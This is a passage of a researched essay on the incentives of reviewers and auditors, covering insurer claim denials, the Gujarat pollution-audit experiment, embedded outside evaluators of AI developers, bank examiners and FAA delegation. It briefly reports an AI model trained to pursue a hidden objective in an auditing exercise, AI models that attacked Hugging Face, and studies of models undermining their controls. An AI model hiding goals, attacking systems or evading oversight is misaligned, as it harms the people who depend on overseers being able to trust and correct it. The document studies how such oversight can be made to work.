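Cigna has a better argument on cost. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, said having doctors read every file would mean hiring many more of them. A full review can cost a few hundred dollars, as much as the test in dispute. If the list of approved conditions is accurate, automatic denial with an easy appeal might be a reasonable way to handle small claims. The doctor's signature would then add nothing, and Cigna could say openly that software had made the decision. The signature does harm if it leads patients or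 regulators to believe that a doctor has considered the case.

A second dispute concerns doctors who did look at individual cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, by Rucker and Armstrong, reports the account of Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, who said that her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and that denying requests was the way to meet the targets. She said the company expected some reviews to take as little as four minutes, and that speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna replied that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. It also said that the reporters' copy of its productivity dashboard was inaccurate and that it was reassessing the dashboard's use, but would not explain what was wrong, according to an article quoted by Ethical Psychology (2024). Day's account fits the multitask model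 closely, but it comes from one employee and the company disputes it.

The PxDx case is still undecided. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that the company broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). That request concerns who can sue together, so a ruling on it would not decide whether Cigna broke the law.

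### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Case managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had targets for how long older patients stayed in nursing homes while recovering from an illness or injury. An algorithm called nH Predict estimated the length of each stay by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that supervisors had told case managers to keep actual stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

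For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, and recovery times vary by much more than that. Even if the target applied to a case manager's average, each patient who needed an extra week would have to be balanced by others who left earlier than predicted.

The target also gave case managers a worse score for correcting the algorithm's errors than for ignoring them, even though case managers are useful mainly when the algorithm is wrong. It may be wrong, for example, because it has no information about the stairs in a patient's home or a new infection. Under the target, the managers would also have seen actual stays match the predictions very closely, which could make the algorithm look more accurate than it was.

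UnitedHealth said that nH Predict was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not decide coverage. It said coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That may be formally correct, but a guide has much more influence over employees whose jobs depend on agreeing with it.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota that month. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The ruling left open whether UnitedHealth had broken a promise that clinical staff would make the decisions.

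The lawsuit alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so these figures are weak evidence of the overall error rate, which could be far below 90% and still be alarming.

### Measures that are harder to game

Reviewers can be measured by how many faults they find instead of how many reviews they finish, but the count depends partly on how many faults there are to find. An inspector who reports 20 of the 100 faults in a bad factory scores higher than one who reports 9 of the 10 in a good factory. If the count affects pay, inspectors can also raise it by reporting trivial faults or splitting one fault into several.

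Appeals depend on people who may not know that a decision was wrong or may not think it worth fighting. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. Nobody appeals a mistaken approval unless the law lets a third party do so.

A manager can learn more by planting errors. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into real X-ray images of luggage, then records whether the screener notices. If Cigna had planted 20 claims that looked like mismatches but had a good medical reason in the file, doctors who never opened the files would have denied all 20.

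In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Results in such an exercise depend on the reviewers' access and methods as well as their diligence, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that they were careless.

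Planted errors have their own limits. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and will take extra care if they know a test is under way. The results cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Small samples also make the results imprecise. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about half to 85%. That is precise enough to identify a team that is barely checking, but not to decide one person's bonus.

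Having a second reviewer repeat a random sample of real reviews avoids the need for artificial cases. The second reviewer should have plenty of time and should not know the first result, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. The organisation must choose the sample after the first review is finished, so that nobody knows which cases to treat with special care. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat went further and tied part of their pay to their accuracy. However, repeats cost more than planted errors and cannot reveal a defect that both reviewers miss.

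| Measure | How to improve the score without reviewing better | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews finished | Spend less time on each | Defects that reviewers missed |
| Share finished on time | Rush the last few and neglect those already late | Defects that reviewers missed |
| Number of findings | Report trivial faults | How many faults there were to find |
| Agreement with an algorithm | Accept its answer | The algorithm's own errors |
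| Decisions overturned on appeal | Make it harder to appeal | Cases that nobody appeals |
| Planted errors caught | Learn to recognise them | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Agreement with a blind repeat | Find out the other reviewer's answer | Errors that both reviewers make |
| Failures after approval | Choose easy cases, or refuse nearly everything | Good products that never got approval |

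Failures after approval are the measure closest to what the public cares about, but they come too late to guide a manager. The FDA studies needed years of follow-up and still had only a few dozen serious cases to analyze. Failure counts are more useful for checking quicker measures, such as the share of planted errors a team catches. If teams that catch more planted errors also approve fewer products that later fail, a manager has good reason to trust the catch rate.

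An organisation can use these measures and still keep a deadline. It could publish the share of reviews finished on time beside the share of planted errors caught, so that a team that speeds up must also show that it still catches errors. The multitask model suggests keeping the reward for speed modest where care is poorly measured.

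## Who hires and pays the reviewer

In many industries, the company seeking approval for its product chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same reviewer next year. That company may prefer a careless reviewer, and so have less use for planted errors and blind repeats, which help a manager who wants careful ones.

Suppose two auditors compete to inspect a kettle factory, and one usually finds faults while the other rarely does. If the factory's owner only needs a clean report, the owner will hire the lenient auditor, who can also charge less because a superficial inspection is cheap. Even if nobody offers a bribe or asks for a lie, the strict auditor loses business and eventually has to relax its standards or close.

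Auditors may not notice their own bias toward a client. Some psychologists argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however honest they mean to be. Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict, because a clean report from an auditor known to be strict is more convincing. This incentive helps only if readers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

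The best test of a different arrangement comes from Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court set up a system of environmental audits because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Plants in certain heavily polluting industries must hire a certified auditor every year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air and waste water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper, since a private audit firm may serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row and the regulator can withdraw its certificate if it files inaccurate reports.

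In practice, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator only skimmed them. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors presumably made up some of the readings.

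Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new set of rules. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 to follow the new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

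A plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit. Each set of readings also had a 20% chance of an independent back-check, in which staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

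In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the college staff to a sample of plants still under the old rules. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare what ordinary auditors reported with what actually came out of the chimneys and pipes.

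Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits claimed. Auditors seem to have written down a safe number instead of paying to measure, which also meant that clean plants got no credit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

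The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the auditors' readings for chimney particles were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when it worked under the new rules. This difference within firms suggests that the reform's measured effect did not come mainly from more honest auditors volunteering for the better-paid work. The problem in Gujarat was therefore mostly the terms on which auditors worked, and replacing the auditors without changing those terms would probably have achieved little.

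About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report.

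The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules strongly influenced the estimate. Capping the highest readings lowered it to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. The researchers had reason to think the extreme readings were real, since those plants had a history of violations.

The same team was also testing extra government inspections at the time. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), gave a preliminary estimate that doubling the inspections reduced pollution by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Changing auditors' incentives seems to have achieved more than sending more inspectors, although the two estimates are too imprecise to say how much more.

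### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The parts also probably depend on one another.

An auditor who invents a plant's readings saves the cost of measuring, c, and keeps the goodwill of a client whose future business is worth L. If the chance of getting caught is b and the penalty is P, cheating pays when

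c + L > b × P

By the researchers' figures, c is about 26,000 rupees. Suppose L is 24,000, the average fee for one audit. Under the old rules hardly anyone checked, so b was close to zero and no realistic penalty would have deterred a dishonest auditor. If b rises to 20%, the penalty must exceed 250,000 rupees to make cheating unprofitable. If the plant also loses the power to choose its auditor, L falls to zero and a penalty of just over 130,000 is enough.

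A higher fee affects this formula through P, because an auditor who might lose the right to do well-paid work has more to fear from a back-check. The fee does not enter the formula directly, since a dishonest auditor can keep it or return part of it to the client.

The bonus for accuracy alone would not have made measuring more profitable than inventing readings. The best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, but an auditor could save 26,000 rupees by not measuring. The auditors had probably come to fear losing their place in the scheme or their certificate, even though the researchers announced no such penalty in the first year.

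There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the scheme. When the bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could have caused the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if they had recently been back-checked, as Duflo and colleagues would expect if the auditors realised that someone might be checking their work at those plants too.

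A regulator that copies only the cheapest part of the package may therefore not get the same results. Random assignment does little if auditors are paid too little to take samples, and back-checks are weak if lenient auditors still get the most work. The researchers roughly estimate that the full package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge the reform, because back-checkers could eventually collude with the auditors.

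### How far Gujarat resembles AI

AI developers choose their outside evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which creates much the same conflict of interest as in other kinds of auditing. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of when they wrote their paper, the audited company hired its auditor directly. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency probably had more business at stake.

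Pollution auditors apparently invented test results, but there is no evidence that AI evaluators do. An evaluator who wants to keep a developer's goodwill is more likely to accept a narrow assignment, drop a request for internal records or describe a bad result gently. Each of these choices could look reasonable, and a back-check of the tests the evaluator ran would not reveal it.

Back-checks are also harder to do for AI than for smoke. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney. A second team of AI evaluators could likewise rerun a test on a saved copy of a model and compare the results. But many findings about AI are judgements, such as that a company's monitoring is good enough, and two competent, unbiased teams may disagree about them.

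Random assignment needs a pool of reviewers who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and each takes time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning or rotating auditors for periods longer than a year when a new auditor has a lot to learn about the client.

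The Gujarat plants reduced their pollution because a regulator that could cut off their electricity would see the report. The EU's AI Office can fine developers, so a similar reform might influence them there. In the US, an honest report would mostly have to influence developers through publicity, lawsuits or their own consciences.

### Evaluators who need permission to look

Fees are a smaller problem for AI evaluators than for the auditors in Gujarat. METR, which works inside Anthropic and also reviews OpenAI, raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a developer's money. Losing access would be much harder to manage, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model, its training records or an interview with the engineers who built it.

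METR's position used to be even weaker. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and others on informal tests before release, for which the companies gave it some non-public access and free computing credits. At the time, it had no formal agreements that required a developer to give it access.

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows the difference access makes. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to find out what its models had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human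 researchers'. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the complaint about the AI agents comes from the investigators themselves.

The investigators would have had little leverage to get a seventh day. A public complaint might have embarrassed OpenAI into agreeing, or made it less willing to invite them again. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh the chance of getting more time against the risk of not being invited back.

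Evaluators that depend on developers for access can still criticize them. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence would not have been enough on its own to support the conclusion. METR also published the gaps it had found in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it a few weeks later. An evaluator with METR's standing has some power over developers because they would find it hard to explain why they had stopped working with it, but a small, unknown evaluator has much less.

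These examples show that METR was willing to publish unwelcome findings. Outsiders cannot tell from them how strong the pressure is, because they cannot see the requests that an evaluator expected to be refused and so never made.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Both companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The terms they settled on that autumn vary a lot, even among OpenAI's four assessors.

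METR assesses Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management in general. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI gave each assessor a narrower subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment of the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

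| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks on site from early December |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
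| Whom they may talk to | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company may remove from a report | Customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

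METR's separate work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave. The two have agreed only in principle on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings, according to ITPro.

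#### Who pays

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. CNA's account of the Anthropic arrangement likewise mentions equipment and an office but no fee. If METR pays its staff from donations, no client can reward it for a favourable report, so it is freer than the Gujarat auditors were.

Goodfire has a good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI, whatever it charges for a review, because OpenAI might one day want to buy it. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work at OpenAI also resembles consulting more than auditing, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. That work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an independent assessment of OpenAI.

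#### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic lets METR start with the access that an internal risk team has, with some exceptions. At OpenAI, Transluce starts from an agreed list and can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for anyone who will handle an unreleased model, but it gives the company a chance to turn away a critic.

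The difference is greatest for conversations between employees and the reviewer. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who wants to warn an outsider about a manager's decision is unlikely to do so if the company will know.

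OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason, according to thezvi, was some form of improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. He warns that the firings could discourage other employees from talking. All three researchers criticised the new agreements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, even though its chief executive had already promised them far more. Being fired may have made the three judge OpenAI harshly, but they also know better than most outsiders what the agreements leave out.

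#### Who may redact or delay

Anthropic can require only narrow redactions, and METR may dispute them in public. OpenAI's right to redact "non-public information" from Transluce's report is much broader, because nearly everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public. In return, Transluce can say whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and will list the access it requested but did not get. Apollo has a similar right to describe the limits on its work. Readers will therefore know that something is missing, but not whether it matters.

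Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could not tell the public, but it could tell OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

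OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept such a delay so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company ignored its own safety policy, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing that. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can publish without prior approval.

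#### Who can end the arrangement

The Gujarat reform took away the plant's power to replace its auditor. Neither company's scheme clearly does the same. Neither CNA nor UA.News reports how much notice Anthropic would have to give METR. Under the voluntary White House accord, a developer could replace a demanding evaluator with an easier one and still keep its promise.

OpenAI hardly needs a right to terminate, because its pilots are short and it can decline to renew them. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating the terms of the second assessment while it writes its report on the first. It receives no fee, but its mission is to examine advanced models, so it has a strong interest in being invited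 back.

Longer fixed terms would reduce this pressure. If a developer committed to an evaluator for three years and could end the agreement early only for a serious breach, such as leaking a model, the evaluator could publish a harsh report in the first year without risking its work in the second. A government or an industry fund could go further and choose the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The evaluator would still need a right to specific records, because the developer could otherwise delay providing them.

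### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom US regulators place inside the largest banks. Both groups work on the company's premises throughout the year, see confidential records and talk to staff.

A bank, by contrast, cannot legally choose its examiners, limit what they read or end their stay. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, charges the largest bank holding companies for their supervision, but it sets the fee, and the companies cannot withhold it because an examiner is strict. This is similar to the central pool in Gujarat. Unlike METR, which can only report problems, examiners can also order a bank to fix them.

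METR's team is also very small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that the volume of internal documents alone would take up most of their time. By comparison, The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. JPMorgan had many times more employees than Anthropic, so the gap is smaller relative to company size. Even so, the examiners did not prevent a trading loss of more than $6 billion that year at an office where none of them worked.

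Silicon Valley Bank is a more useful comparison because the Fed published a detailed review of its own mistakes in supervising the bank. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. It had a dedicated team of examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, though it was not among the giant banks that get the closest supervision.

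Those examiners had legal powers, wide access and no fear of dismissal by the bank. They had also found many of its weaknesses. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review of the failure and released it that April. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix its problems quickly enough.

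Staffing was part of the explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of the US banking sector grew by 37% while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to cover. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the Fed moved it from a group of regional banks to a group of larger banks, where it had a new supervisory team and stricter standards. The new team took until August 2022 to issue its first full set of ratings. An AI evaluator could fall behind in the same way if a developer's internal use of AI grows faster than the evaluator's team.

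But the examiners were also slow to act on what they knew. In late 2021 they found serious weaknesses in the bank's plans for a sudden loss of deposits, yet they did not downgrade its overall rating until the following August. They then began preparing a formal agreement that would require the bank to improve, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. They had also noticed problems with the bank's handling of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding until November 2022.

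Staff told the review they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The review traced this partly to a change in the Fed's policy under earlier leadership. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, objected that the report was one board member's work and called for an independent investigation. The political explanation is therefore disputed, but the finding of slow escalation is much less disputed because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion.

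Working inside a company can also put pressure on reviewers to be gentle. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff for a confidential report on the New York Fed, and found that examiners inside large banks were often too deferential and sometimes adopted the banks' point of view. METR's six reviewers will share an office with people who worry about many of the same risks, so the reviewers may come to like and trust them. Rotating the reviewers would help, but the team would lose some of what each has learned about the company.

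Silicon Valley Bank's failure weakens the analogy. Even if Anthropic gave METR everything a bank examiner has, including the power to give orders, a serious problem could go unresolved for a year after it was found. METR does have an advantage over bank examiners because it can publish what it finds at Anthropic, so it does not have to wait for a committee to approve an enforcement action. Examiners must keep their findings confidential, partly because publishing them could start a run on a bank, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had no way to learn about the 31 open findings.

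METR could use that right to prevent slow escalation. For each serious problem, it could agree with Anthropic on a deadline for fixing it, and say publicly if the company misses the deadline. At OpenAI, Transluce could do this only for problems in models the company has already released.

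## Reviewers employed by the company they review

Bank examiners work inside a bank, but the bank does not employ them. In US aircraft certification, the person who approves part of a new aircraft often works for its manufacturer. Under this arrangement, called delegation, a regulator transfers approval tasks to employees of the company it regulates. Delegates usually know the product far better than a visiting inspector could. However, the manufacturer sets their pay and wants to sell the aircraft.

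### How a manufacturer approves its own aircraft

The FAA delegates because it cannot examine everything itself. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) counted more than 200,000 aircraft, 1,600 approved manufacturers and 5,400 operators in US civil aviation. The FAA's certification offices had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors. One manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The FAA told the auditors that aircraft production and repairs would face unacceptable delays without delegation.

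Companies have held some form of this authority since 1956. In 2005 the FAA created a single programme, Organization Designation Authorization, to replace several older schemes, and about 80 companies belonged to it ten years later. Each company is responsible for reviewing its delegates' work, and the FAA is supposed to check that the company has the people and procedures to do that well.

Suppose Boeing redesigns a fuel pump. Its design engineers test the pump and write up the results. A delegate in a separate Boeing unit compares the results with the FAA's regulations and approves the design if it complies. The FAA might never look at the pump, although it can keep the decision for itself if the design is new or risky. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* explains that Boeing's delegates legally represent the FAA even though Boeing employs and pays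 them.

Delegates can work on several kinds of approval. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the regulations, while an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. An aircraft can therefore pass its final inspection even if its design is dangerous.

The FAA could not realistically take all this work back. View from the Wing, a travel blog, puts the number of Boeing engineers at 40,000 to 45,000. Even if the FAA had assigned all 700 of its engineers to Boeing in 2015, the company would have had roughly 60 times as many.

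### Forty people for Boeing

The 2015 audit began with a request from Peter DeFazio, a Democratic congressman who doubted that the FAA had the resources to supervise its delegates. The auditors visited six manufacturers, five of them chosen at random, and the six FAA offices that oversaw them.

The FAA used a computer model to estimate how many staff it needed. For this kind of oversight, the model used the average staff time per company regardless of size, so a maker of cabin interiors counted the same as a maker of airliners. The model also left out the FAA's largest oversight office, which had about 40 staff and dealt only with Boeing. An FAA manager said that Boeing was large and unusual, and that the agency wanted to improve other parts of the model before adding that office.

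The FAA had no good way to tell whether forty people were enough. Managers divided up staff by discussing what each office needed. Team leaders at four of the six offices were worried about staffing and had a backlog of projects awaiting approval. One manager asked for more people and was told to borrow some from another office, which took about six months to arrange and added only a little coverage.

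In the 2014 financial year, 70 of the 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on the six teams did not complete the minimum number of inspections. Officials at headquarters said that each person had to complete at least one item a year from an 18-item checklist. Some of the 70 probably thought they had done enough, because the teams believed that one inspection for each technical specialty would do. One item a year is a low bar, and headquarters had not made sure that its staff knew about the requirement.

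The inspections that did happen often focused on trivial matters. The FAA also audited each company every two years, and about half of the 123 findings from audits of five companies were minor paperwork errors. One company had put its marketing name on a technical document instead of its official name. Another had left informal notes in a project folder, and the company and the FAA took over a year to resolve the matter.

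Meanwhile the FAA made little use of a better source, the self-audits that companies had to send it. Four of these recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, and the auditors warned that such pressure could lead people to rush safety-critical work. FAA offices varied in how they reviewed the audits, and some missed the chance to examine those companies more closely.

FAA oversight was most limited at suppliers, the firms that build components for the manufacturers. The six companies had 411 delegates at suppliers, 101 of them abroad. The FAA reviewed the work of 16, all in the US. It did not oversee any of the delegated work at a supplier that built fuselages that year.

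### What nine checks can reveal

One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 delegates in manufacturing and reviewed the work of only nine in a year. The inspector general's statistician said a sound sample would have included almost 60. The FAA inspector blamed the small number partly on limited resources and travel.

The difference between nine and 60 is easier to judge with an example. Suppose there are exactly 400 delegates and 20 of them, or 5%, are unsound, meaning that they approve work they should reject. The inspector chooses delegates at random and always recognises an unsound one. The chance that the first delegate is sound is 380/400. If so, the chance that the next is also sound is 379/399, and so on. The chance of catching at least one unsound delegate in nine checks is therefore

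1 − (380/400 × 379/399 × … × 372/392) ≈ 37%

With 60 checks, it is about 96%. The table shows how the chance changes with the number of unsound delegates.

| Unsound delegates among 400 | Chance of catching at least one in 9 checks | Chance of catching at least one in 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 15% |
| 4 | 9% | 48% |
| 20 | 37% | 96% |
| 40 | 62% | Over 99% |

Nine clean checks are very little evidence that the other delegates are sound. If all nine delegates checked are sound, the inspector can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 28% of the 400 are unsound. Sixty clean checks lower that figure to about 5%.

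Even 60 checks would probably miss a single bad delegate. The statistician calculated that sample size to estimate the share of delegates with a problem to within ten percentage points, with 90% confidence. That estimate is useful for judging a company's system as a whole, but one careless delegate in a critical job can approve a fatal defect.

If a quick check detects an unsound delegate only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to about 20% with nine checks and 79% with 60.

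An inspector who knew which delegates were struggling could do better with nine checks than the table suggests. But the FAA gave its staff no guidance on which delegates to check. For the four audited companies that certified aircraft or engines, it also did not keep the data that would have let inspectors focus on the delegates who issued airworthiness certificates.

The FAA accepted six of the audit's nine recommendations and partly accepted the rest. It wanted to reword the recommendation on sampling so that the guidance would cover the review of "key aircraft certification functions" and no longer mention the delegates who perform them. The auditors objected that this did not fully meet their aim.

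### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors.

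By then DeFazio chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed mistaken assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report's five main factors included production pressure, Boeing's influence over the FAA, and "conflicted representation" among the delegates.

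The committee found several cases in which delegates did not pass important information to the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, one delegate raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the agency, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. In another case, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the test result, but the committee called its silence inexcusable.

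These cases show the value and the weakness of delegates. People inside Boeing noticed the danger years before an outside inspector was likely to, but what they knew did not reach anyone who could refuse the certificate.

In a November 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the delegates who answered had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how often pressure changed a decision. But worry about reporting pressure might keep delegates quiet, which is a serious problem for a system that depends on them to speak up.

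Braver delegates alone would not have been enough, because the FAA did not always listen to its own experts. FAA managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The House committee regarded this as regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee answered that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the regulations were flawed. But the MAX is only one case, and flying became much safer during the decades when delegates were approving much of the work. The crashes are good evidence that delegation can fail disastrously, but they do not show that government engineers would have done better overall.

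### What changed after the crashes

In a December 2020 law, Congress required the FAA to approve each new delegate at manufacturers of large airliners and barred supervisors at these companies from interfering with delegates' work. The law also set up an expert panel, which reviewed Boeing from March 2023 to February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, used seven surveys and carried out over 250 interviews.

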